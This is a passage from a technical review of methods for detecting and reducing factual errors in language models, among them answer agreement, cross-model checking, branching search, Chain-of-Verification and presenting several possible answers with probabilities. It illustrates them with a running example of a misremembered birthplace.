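Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely above chance, for tuned models. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results, where semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on models that had also had assistant training. They describe drawing samples only for high-confidence errors. If they also computed the 0.51 on confident answers, that selection would explain much of the fall. Otherwise, the newer models or the lower sampling temperature (0.7 instead of 1) may explain it.

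The trend also depends on the questions. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, tested six measures of agreement between five samples and reported the best for each model:

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | People and things of varying fame (PopQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.79 |

On trivia, agreement among a model's answers predicted correctness much less well for the two commercial models than for the small open one. It was a better predictor on the second set, but some errors still repeated. For example, when asked for the occupation of an obscure person, a model sometimes gave the same common answer, such as "politician", every time.

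No measure of agreement worked well on questions that have no answer. The three models gave confident, invented answers to between 88% and 93% of these questions, and the best measure had an AUROC of 0.59. Drawing more samples would not necessarily help, because a model may invent the same answer each time.

Asking the strongest current models the same question repeatedly may reveal few errors of some kinds. When GPT-6.2 Astra failed one of the easy, mostly visual prompts that Kelly and colleagues used, it nearly always failed every attempt, so a vote among its answers could correct few of its errors. But the wrong answers may have differed from one another, in which case comparing them would still reveal some uncertainty.

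### Rewording the question

If an error depends on the exact wording of the prompt, rewording it may expose the error. Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and five decoding settings. They checked that the new wordings did not, on average, make the right answer more probable, so any right answers were unlikely to come from added hints. About ten wordings were enough to show, for most errors, whether any wording would correct them.

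Changing the decoding settings mattered less. The Llama model tested produced identical text under different settings only 34% of the time, but its answers were classified the same way 85% of the time.

Rewording a question is better at revealing doubt than at finding the right answer by a vote. When at least one wording corrected a model's error, typically only 17% of the wordings produced a right answer for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. If the wordings were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 84% of the time for the Gemma model and 75% for the Llama model. That would be enough to show disagreement among the answers, but a vote would often select a wrong one.

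Errors that persist through every rewording remain hard to detect. When Kim's group re-evaluated 14 detection methods on two models, they found that the methods responded more strongly to answers that already expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. For the persistent errors, the models' internal values were more informative than anything in their output, which agrees with the results of Tan and colleagues.

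### Comparing different models

A false association that one model learned may be absent from another. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same errors consistently. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal values and combined the two probes' scores:

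score = (1 − λ) × s(first model) + λ × s(second model)

The researchers set the weight λ, which is between 0 and 1, to the value that worked best on separate validation questions. With the second model, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Much of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, but the probe on the larger model alone scored 0.874. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the combined score used only the second model. A developer who can run the larger model could use it to answer the questions directly. Llama 3.2 3B provides stronger evidence for combining different models, because it raised the score to 0.845 despite being smaller than the model it was checking.

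Chauhan got mixed results from using a second model to judge answers. When GPT-4o judged Llama 3 8B's answers to the PopQA questions, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the best measure of agreement. But on GPT-4o's own trivia answers, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.65, no better than agreement between GPT-4o's samples. Models trained on similar web text may learn the same misconception, in which case the second model can't detect the first one's error.

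A second model can help check an answer without generating any text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the second model once over the first model's answer and measures how improbable the tokens are under the second model, while methods based on repeated samples typically need three to five complete answers. The paper doesn't claim that its method is always more accurate. The second model may also assign low probability to a correct answer that is worded unusually.

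*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reduces computation in another way. It first compares the original model's samples with each other and consults a second model for comparison only if their agreement falls in a middle range. The paper reports that combining the two comparisons can help even if the second model is weaker. But checking the original model's samples first leaves self-consistent errors undetected. If all ten samples were "Lyon", their agreement would be above the middle range, and the program would accept the answer without consulting the second model.

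## Trials of branching, backtracking and checking

A vote among ten answers compares finished texts. Other methods return to an earlier choice while the answer is unfinished, or check a draft before the user sees it. If models commit to an answer too early, these methods should help most when they act before the model commits or prevent it from seeing the text it committed to.

### Branching on the first token

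Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, varied only the first token of each answer:

1. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens.
2. From each one, the model continues by greedy decoding, which gives ten complete texts.
3. The program finds the final answer in each text, such as a number, and measures how clearly the model preferred its tokens:

   Δ = (1/n) Σ [p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token)]

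   where the sum runs over the n tokens of the final answer.
4. It returns the answer with the highest Δ, or adds up Δ for texts that agree and returns the answer with the highest total.

When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM 2 answered under greedy decoding that he was born in an odd year, with a Δ of 0.117. When decoding started from the fourth most probable first token instead, it wrote "1964, an even year", with a Δ of 0.949. The model could produce the right birth year, but its most probable first token led it to answer without stating the year first.

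Wang and Zhou compared several ways of choosing among the ten texts, using 100 school maths problems and the same even-or-odd question about celebrities:

| Method | Maths | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one text | 44% | 57% |
| Ten texts, most probable one | 37% | 55% |
| Ten texts, most probable per token | 51% | 57% |
| Ten texts, highest Δ | 72% | 95% |

Because every text was decoded greedily after its first token, the differences between texts must have come from that token. This fits the forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues found. The point of branching also mattered. In one maths problem, later branches seldom reached the right answer once the model had begun with the wrong answer "5", but on the birth-year questions, branching partway through could still work.

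Much of the benefit of branching comes from letting the model reason before it answers, and telling the model to think step by step does this with less computation. On the full set of maths problems, PaLM 2 scored 63.2% with ten branches and 75.1% with a single response and that instruction. Instruction-tuned models more often begin with reasoning even without branching. On the same problems, branching added 15.2 percentage points for the base version of Mistral 7B and 7.0 for the tuned version.

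The method would not help in the invented example. The model's odds for Lyon, Lille and Nice don't change with the opening, so greedy decoding from ten different openings would produce Lyon ten times.

### Searching through partial solutions

An earlier method branches at every step of a solution. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. GPT-4 proposed several next equations, then rated each resulting position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best positions and repeated this until it had three equations.

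This search solved 74 of 100 hard games. A single chain of reasoning solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. Even a perfect judge choosing among the 100 chains would have solved only 49%.

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, a chain that starts with "4 + 9" is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. It would have to start again to reach the solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

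The researchers also tried 20 small crosswords. The program filled in one word at a time and went back whenever GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible to solve. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for a single chain of reasoning and 20% for a version that never went back. That version was also limited to 20 steps instead of 100, so the lack of backtracking may not explain the whole difference.

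GPT-4's judgements were sometimes wrong. It took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", and a mistake like this can make the program abandon a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from abandoning positions, it found the correct solution to four crosswords, three of which the full method had missed. But it got fewer words right overall than the full method, and it chose only one of the four solutions as its best.

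### Branching only where the model is uncertain

If the model is nearly sure of the next token, branching there mostly produces duplicates. Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, therefore branched only where the next-token distribution was widely spread:

1. The program keeps four partial solutions and lets the model extend each by one reasoning step.
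2. If the entropy at any token exceeds a threshold, the program cuts the text back to the first such token and generates four continuations from there.
3. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to judge steps in maths solutions, scores all the candidates.
4. The program keeps the best four and repeats.

If u of K partial solutions reach an uncertain token and each of those gets W continuations, the program has to score

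K + (W − 1) × u

candidates. With K = W = 4 and one uncertain solution, that is 7 instead of the 16 needed to branch everywhere.

The table compares this method with ordinary decoding and with a beam search that branches at every step and uses the same judge. The last test consists of practice questions for a financial analysts' exam.

| Model and test | Ordinary | Branching everywhere | Branching when uncertain |
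|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths (MATH-500) | 41.8% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths (MATH-500) | 82.4% | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, competition maths (AIME) | 18.9% | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, finance | 51.7% | 57.4% | 61.4% |

The selective method also ran 31% to 75% faster than branching everywhere, but some of its accuracy gains were small. On the AIME set, the gain was three problems out of 90.

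The score also depends on the threshold. At 0.5 bits, Qwen3 8B scored only 69% on MATH-500, far below its score with ordinary decoding. Li and colleagues say they chose the threshold on separate validation questions, but several of their validation scores match the main test scores to two decimal places. If the validation and test questions were the same, the reported results are somewhat too favourable.

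High entropy seems to be a useful signal. Li and colleagues examined 50 entropy spikes and found that 39 led to a flawed step, though this count alone doesn't show how often steps without a spike were flawed. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a better comparison and found that branching at random positions did significantly worse than branching equally often at uncertain ones. Their program also skipped tokens with little attention to any earlier token, since uncertainty between "the" and "it" may not reflect uncertainty about the answer.

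The main measure was the share of problems for which at least one of 20 answers was right. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the tree raised it from 80.6% to 83.4% on MATH-500, and from 7 to 11 out of 30 on the 2025 AIME. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the tree lowered it from 88.4% to 85.6% on MATH-500. A user needs one answer, so a gain on this measure is useful only if there is a way to pick the right answer out of the 20.

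### Why puzzles suit search better than facts

A program can check a Game of 24 solution by doing the arithmetic and code by running tests, but nobody can check a birthplace by calculation. To choose Lille over Lyon, a scorer needs some information about where the woman was born.

Suppose a share p of the candidate answers is right, and a scorer accepts right answers with probability r and wrong ones with probability w. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

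p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

In the Lille example, p is 0.3. The result depends heavily on w:

| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | 95% | 18% |

In the third row, the scorer can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the search doesn't help. In the last row, the scorer shares the model's false association with Lyon. Adding more branches won't help in either case, because the scorer treats the extra candidates the same way.

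Scoring by the model's own probabilities has this weakness. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) describes a search that opens more branches where entropy is higher and scores them by the total log-probability of the text. The search would probably explore all three cities, but it would still return Lyon if the sentences were otherwise equally probable.

A scorer trained to recognize false statements may do better. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) presents HaluSearch, a tree search in which such a model scores each step of an answer. A second trained model determines when the search is worth the extra computation and when a quick answer is enough. On both Chinese and English questions, HaluSearch outperformed other methods that reduce hallucinations without retraining the answering model. This is plausible because probes can detect some false answers from a model's internal values even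 when all the sampled answers agree. But the search produced the scorer's training data, so the scorer may have learned some of the answering model's errors.

The choice of scorer also affects results in maths. When Li and colleagues replaced their scorer with another of similar size, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH-500 fell from 44.2% to 39.4%. Both scorers were much larger than the model they were scoring, so some of the gains for small models may reflect the scorer's ability. In the Game of 24, by contrast, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the scoring. The search solved 64% of games with GPT-4 proposing and the weaker GPT-3.5 scoring, but 31% with the roles reversed.

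Yao and colleagues also tried a simple version of their search on 100 yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts. It got 83 right, compared with 82 for a single chain of reasoning. They say the gain was small because the model lacked knowledge that better reasoning could not supply.

### Going back after a doubtful token

In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) began by branching at the first token, as Wang and Zhou did, but spaced their choices more widely, taking the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 8th most probable tokens and so on. They did this because the top few often led to the same mistake. When asked what three wars had in common, for example, a model called them diplomatic initiatives if its answer started with any of the three most probable tokens, and historical wars only if it started with the eighth.

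Their program then looked for the first point in each text where the chosen token's probability dipped below 20%. It stepped back one token and let the model continue from two alternatives. The researchers tested when to step back with the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had to answer questions about a passage in the prompt:

| Where the program stepped back | Questions affected | Wrong answers corrected, as a share of those | Final score |
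|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | n/a | 52.7 |
| At a random token | 100% | 18.1% | 52.0 |
| Late in the text | 100% | 20.4% | 51.8 |
| At the first dip | 28% | 36.5% | 54.6 |

The advantage of the first dip supports the idea that a program should go back before the model settles on a wrong answer. In one example, the model was drifting towards "defensive end", and going back early led it to the right answer, "linebacker".

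The table also shows that more corrections do not always mean a higher final score. Stepping back at the first dip corrected 0.28 × 0.365, or about 10%, of all answers, but raised the final score by only 1.9 points. Random backtracking corrected 18% and lowered the score. The new branches must have made some right answers wrong, or corrected errors that the other branches would have outvoted anyway.

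Suppose a model's accuracy is a, and revision corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × s

If a model is right 90% of the time and revision spoils 5% of its right answers, it loses 4.5 percentage points. It must then correct 45% of its wrong answers to break even. If it were right 50% of the time, correcting 5% of its wrong answers would be enough. The more accurate the model, the more it matters to revise only answers that show some sign of an error.

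### Models trained to revise their reasoning

In the methods so far, a program deletes text and has the model try again. Reasoning models instead revise by adding text, such as "Wait" followed by a second calculation. Reinforcement learning can produce this habit without examples of it. When the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets full reward if it makes an error, corrects it and ends with the right answer. It gets no reward if it leaves the error in place or abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Training therefore favours revisions that correct errors over those that introduce them.

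The restart experiments showed that such models can recover from an early error, but knowing that an answer is wrong is often not enough. In the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues told GPT-4 when its answer was incorrect and asked it to reflect and try again, up to ten times. Its success rate rose from 7.3% to 27%, far below the 74% that the search achieved without being told which answers were right. GPT-4 may have stayed close to its failed attempts because it could see them all while it revised. The search also explored many more positions, which could explain some of the gap.

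Many revisions probably change nothing. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning, mostly by removing tokens that come after the answer has first appeared. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) takes a related approach during training. When a correct solution is too long, it gives less credit to high-entropy tokens in the excess part because they may lead to more checking or backtracking. It doesn't reduce credit for earlier high-entropy tokens, since the model may need them to explore. Both methods risk removing a check that would have caught an error, so the reduction in tokens has to be weighed against any loss of accuracy.

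For a bare fact, a second look helps mainly if the model has stored the fact, as Calderon and colleagues found.

### Checking a draft that the model can't see

In a method called Chain-of-Verification, the model finishes a draft and then questions it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the process into four steps:

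1. The model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago.

The commitment theory makes a prediction about the third step. If the model treats its own draft as evidence, it should repeat more errors when the draft is in view. Dhuliawala and his co-authors compared several versions of the method using Llama 65B, a base model, with greedy decoding throughout. In the "joint" version, the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft. In the "two-step" version, it answered them all in a new prompt without the draft. In the "factored" version, every question had its own prompt. The figures are the shares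 of listed names, or of facts in biographies, that were correct:

| Version | People by birthplace and profession | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint: draft in view | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step: draft hidden | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored: draft hidden | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with an explicit comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

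Hiding the draft helped in every test. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's earlier statements bias its later ones, and random sampling can't explain the result because none was used. But the draft's influence was only partial. In the first test, the model gained 12 points with the draft in view and at most another 7 with it hidden. Hiding the draft also wasn't the only difference, because in the joint version the model wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt. And a model may tend to repeat any text in its prompt, whether or not it wrote that text.

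A yes-or-no question such as "Was she born in Lyon?" repeats the draft's claim, while an open question such as "Where was she born?" leaves it out. On the Wikipedia categories, with the draft hidden, 22% of names were correct after open questions and 19% after yes-or-no questions. With the draft visible, 15% were correct after either type. This is what we would expect if seeing the claim causes the bias, but there were only 55 test questions.

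Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the first test's drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Commitment does not explain all of this gap, because listing people born in a city requires recalling people from a place, while the checking question requires recalling a place from a person. In the experiments on stored facts, models could often recall a fact in only one direction.

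In the last row, the model also marks which facts in the draft conflict with its new answers. This explicit comparison added 7.7 points, more than hiding the draft did. The model had apparently often produced the information it needed but failed to use it in the rewrite.

The method removes some true statements along with the false ones. In the two-step version of the first test, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The loss of true statements was smaller for biographies. Multiplying the number of facts by the share that were correct gives about 9.3 true and 7.3 false facts per draft, and 8.8 true and 3.5 false facts after the full procedure.

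In the Lille example, checking could catch an error caused by random sampling, but not the model's most likely error. If the draft answer was Nice, a separate question answered by greedy decoding would return Lyon, and the conflict would reveal a mistake. A draft answer of Lyon would pass the check because greedy decoding would return Lyon again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering questions and combines self-checking with retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents.

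### Paying for second thoughts

All these methods need more computation than a single answer. Branching on ten first tokens takes about ten times as much. In the Game of 24, the tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, compared with about 67 for a single chain, and cost $0.74 per game at 2023 prices. The factored version of Chain-of-Verification would need eight runs of the model to check a list of five names: one for the draft, one to write the questions, five to answer them and one for the rewrite. The model can answer the five questions at the same time, so the delay grows less than the computation.

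Training a model to reason for longer improved accuracy on the finance questions more than selective branching did. Qwen3 8B scored 51.7% without its thinking mode and 68.8% with it. Combining thinking with selective branching raised the score to 73.0%, but an answer then took about 280 seconds on average, compared with 60 seconds for branching without thinking.

Giving a model more time to answer is a poor substitute for knowledge it lacks. Chain-of-Verification improved biographies of both well-known and obscure people. It was more accurate on the more common facts than PerplexityAI, which searches for documents before it answers, but PerplexityAI was more accurate on very rare facts.

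## Trials of presenting several possibilities at once

Voting, searching and checking all end with a program choosing one answer for the reader. In the Lille example that answer is usually Lyon, and the reader never learns that the model gave Lille a probability of 30%. A system could instead show the alternatives and leave the choice to the reader, who may have information about the woman that the model lacks.

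### Keeping the branches

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described a language model as a "multiverse generator". Sampling several continuations of a text, then continuing each one, produces a tree. Reynolds and McDonell distinguished two reasons why the branches differ. In interpretational multiplicity, the text leaves facts about the present open, such as whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil. In dynamic multiplicity, events can unfold in different ways from the same facts. The possible birthplaces that the commitment theory averages over are a case of interpretational multiplicity, because the woman's birthplace is fixed but the text doesn't reveal it.

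A writing tool built with GPT-3 keeps continuations as a tree. One view shows the tree, and another shows a single branch as continuous text. Another tool, Loom, also keeps continuations as a tree, so a user can return to any earlier point and follow a different branch.

Reynolds and McDonell suggested branching where the probability is spread out, much like the search methods that branch only where a model is uncertain. The program draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would need all three cities after "She was born in", because no two of them total more than 80%. After "Lyon", the single token "Rhône" would nearly always be enough, so the tree would rarely split there.

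The evidence that the tool helps is thin. Five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of fiction with it, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom. Reynolds and McDonell also found that a poorly designed interface could overwhelm users or make the text feel less like their own.

One objection to the multiverse view is that it fits anything with many branches. A chess engine scores the possible moves at each turn, and a simple formula can convert those scores into probabilities, so it would be a multiverse generator too. Poker, unlike chess, has hidden facts, so even the distinction between the two kinds of multiplicity isn't special to language. The objection counts against the view as an explanation of language models, but not against using the tree to display their output.

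MIT CSAIL's *Conceptual Multiverse Demo* branches on questions instead of tokens. The AI works through a series of questions, and different answers lead to different outputs.

### Many outputs in one picture

For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers said that a single output could mislead them, so they often sampled five to ten to see the range. One researcher had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. But the researchers found long lists of outputs overwhelming, and they had no agreed way to measure how much texts differ. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

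Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, which draws many outputs as paths through one graph:

1. The program splits each output into words and links each word to the next.
2. It merges words from different outputs if their meaning and context are similar enough, unless the merger would create a loop.
3. It collapses stretches without branches into single nodes.
4. It draws every output as one continuous line through the graph.

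The last step keeps readers from attributing to the model a combination it never wrote. If one output places the woman in Lyon by the Rhône, another places her in Nice by the sea, and the two share some words between those details, a plain graph would also contain a path from Lyon to the sea.

A slider fades words that occur in few outputs. This makes common patterns easier to see, but it could hide a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

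In three online studies, participants used both the graph and a plain list of the same outputs:

| Task | People compared | More accurate view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answering questions about one set of 20 outputs | 26 | List | 5.7 points |
| Finding differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 points |

The first two comparisons exclude participants who ran out of time with one of the views, including 18 of the 44 people in the second study. Most participants liked the idea of combining the views, and 80% of comments on it were positive.

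All the outputs described monsters and places for a fantasy game, so none of the studies tested whether people notice false statements. A reader who wants to know where someone was born has to pick out specific details, as in the second and third tasks, where the list did better. For answers as short as a city name, a count such as "Lyon 5, Lille 3, Nice 2" would probably be clearer than either view.

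An interface can only display alternatives that the model produces. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, the answer was Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing varied.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a change to the prompt meant to produce more variety. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke.

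The method is meant to counter mode collapse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to raters' preference for typical text. By their analysis, when several answers seem equally good to the raters, assistant training changes each answer's base-model probability p to a value proportional to

p^γ

where γ is greater than 1. If raters couldn't tell which birthplace was right and γ were 3, the odds of 50%, 30% and 20% would become about 78%, 17% and 5%. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set, closer to what the base model would have produced.

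In the Lille example, the ideal response would be "Lyon, 50%; Lille, 30%; Nice, 20%". The reader would see the correct city among the options and know to check which one is right. Another version of the prompt restricts responses to those with probabilities below 10%. This suits fiction, but here it would exclude all three cities and push the model towards places to which it gives even lower probabilities.

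In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. After preference training, the model's poems had 24% of the base model's variety with an ordinary prompt and 67% with Verbalized Sampling.

Asking for a list without probabilities provides part of the benefit. People rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model wrote a list, and 3.01 when the list included probabilities. For stories, the ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the probabilities made more difference than they did for jokes.

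Zhang and colleagues ran two tests with factual questions. In the first, eight models answered questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state", 100 times each. In the second, nine models gave five answers to each of 300 questions with one correct answer. These are the averages:

| Prompt | Correct answers found, of all possible | Responses that were correct | One-answer questions: top answer right | At least one of five right |
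|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10% | 100% | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning, then one answer | 8% | 100% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| A list | 64% | 96% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 96% | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning, then a list with probabilities | 68% | 96% | 34.8% | 48.5% |

When asked for a list of answers with probabilities, the models named far more of the correct answers to questions that had many, but about four in a hundred responses were wrong. On questions with one correct answer, asking for the list raised the chance that the right answer appeared at all by only 1.8 percentage points. Having the models reason first helped more, whether or not they were asked for a list.

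The averages combine very different results for individual models. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 25.6% to 38.3%, though a list without probabilities gave almost the same result. For Qwen3-235B, the share fell from 60.3% to 49.8%.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions the value of the probabilities. GPT-4o, giving as many as 100 answers to each question, found 92.8% of the correct ones when simply asked for all possible answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Part of that gap came from where the instructions were placed. The Verbalized Sampling instructions were in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, and GPT-4o found only 76.3% when the simple request was put there too.

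### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

A stated probability of 30% for Lille could match how often the model names Lille when asked, how often texts mention Lille, or how often such an answer is right, and these frequencies can all differ.

Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the 50 US states with how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude, compared with 0.44 for a list that gave every state the same probability. But when they asked for one state at a time, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The stated probabilities were therefore much closer to the frequencies in web text than to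 the models' own behaviour. Frequency in text also does not measure truth, since web pages may repeat a misconception more often than the correct answer.

Models can fail to follow a distribution even when the user specifies it. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly state that figure, but its token probabilities don't match it when it simulates the coin. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked models to draw a single value from a specified distribution. The results failed statistical tests even for Gemini 3 Pro, so using a larger or newer model did not solve the problem.

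Asking a model for several values at once can make its answers look more random. When asked to roll a die, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered 4. With Verbalized Sampling, which produced five rolls per response, the overall frequencies were nearly equal. But a model could also produce nearly equal frequencies by avoiding repeats within each response, which a fair die does not do.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) finds that models are often better at judging whether a sample fits a distribution than at producing one that does, so it has the model accept or reject proposed samples. This helps when the user knows the right distribution, but nobody knows it in the birthplace example.

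Evidence is mixed on whether stated probabilities predict correctness. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models divided 100% among candidate answers. This improved calibration on several sets of questions with a fixed range of answers, especially for smaller models. But on competition maths, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was less well calibrated this way than when it stated its confidence in a single answer.

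### Dividing the possibilities before sampling

Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleStrat*, borrowed a technique from opinion polling. Pollsters divide a population into groups, called strata, and sample from each so that no group is missed. SimpleStrat has the model do this with possible answers:

1. The model proposes questions that would split the answers roughly in half, such as whether a US state lies east or west of the Mississippi.
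2. It estimates what share of the answers falls on each side. If there are several questions, the program multiplies the shares to get a probability for each combination.
3. The program draws a combination at random, adds it to the prompt and asks for an answer.

The probability of an answer s is then

P(s) = Σ ρ(l) × P(s | prompt with l)

where l is a stratum and ρ(l) is its estimated share. The random choice of stratum provides variety even if the model always gives the same answer within each one.

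When asked to name a state, GPT-4 gave "California" a probability of 87%. Raising the temperature did little to fix this bias. In 100 attempts to name one of the Great Lakes at a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4o named Lake Huron once and never named Lake Ontario, while SimpleStrat produced all five lakes. On 105 questions with an average of 28.7 correct answers each, SimpleStrat raised the share of correct answers found with GPT-4o by up to 5 percentage points. For four Llama models, it reduced the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution by 0.36. On a smaller, hand-picked set of questions, the share of correct answers found rose by about 20 points and the divergence fell by 1.14.

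Wong and colleagues designed the method for questions with many equally good answers. The birthplace shows why it doesn't carry over to questions with only one. Suppose the model divides France into north and south of Paris, or into coast and inland, and gives each half a share of 50%. Within each half, it keeps its original odds for the cities there:

| City | Ordinary sampling | North or south | Coast or inland |
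|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| Lille (true) | 30% | 50% | 18.8% |
| Nice | 20% | 14.3% | 50% |

Lille's probability rises to 50% or falls to about 19%, depending on a division of France that is unrelated to the evidence about the woman. Every region of the United States contains a correct answer to "Name a state", but only one half of France contains her birthplace. A prompt about the other half would add a false premise to the question, and false premises generally made models less accurate in the experiments described earlier.

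Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the strata the model chooses and the shares it estimates for them. Users can at least read and change both before sampling.

### Summarizing the spread in one answer

A reader may prefer a single sentence, such as "She was probably born in Lyon, but it could have been Lille or Nice." Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can write such summaries of their own possible answers. They developed a score called SelfReflect:

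1. The model answers a question 50 times by sampling.
2. The program takes another sampled answer and hides one word.
3. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. The score is the difference between the two predicted distributions, averaged over many words, answers and questions.

A good summary should lead the second model to the same predictions as the answers would. If the summary mentions only Lyon, the model will predict "Lyon" for the missing city, whereas given the 50 answers it would predict Lille or Nice about half the time. In a check on 1,000 questions, SelfReflect rated a good summary better than one that left out some possibilities 94% of the time.

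The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 1,000. Lower scores are better:

| Model | One greedy answer, no summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 103 | 104 | 89 |

When these models reasoned about the possible answers and summarized them, the summary described the actual spread of their answers less well than a bare answer did. They could not report this spread without sampling, but they did better when a program first sampled 20 answers and gave them to the model to summarize.

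Kirchhof and colleagues looked at the errors of Qwen2.5 72B. Its sampled answers differed on 46% of questions, and a single greedy answer did not show this. On another 36% of questions, the summary offered several possibilities although the samples all agreed. This happened on two-thirds of the questions where the samples agreed.

SelfReflect measures whether a summary matches the model's answers, not whether those answers are true. In a separate check, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of greedy answers, 74.1% of summaries after reasoning and 76.0% of summaries based on samples. Some of this gain is expected, because a text that names more possibilities is more likely to include the right one.

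Training may work better than prompting. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) changed the goal of reinforcement learning in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* so that a model learns to give several candidate answers in one response. Their trained models needed fewer tokens to do this than competing approaches did.

### Holding several possibilities inside the computation

Superposed Decoding, a 2024 method by Shen and others listed in Gwern's *‘NN sampling’ directory*, produces several drafts in a single pass. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Superposed Decoding gives the model a weighted average of the latest vectors from all the drafts. After "She was born in", the input could be

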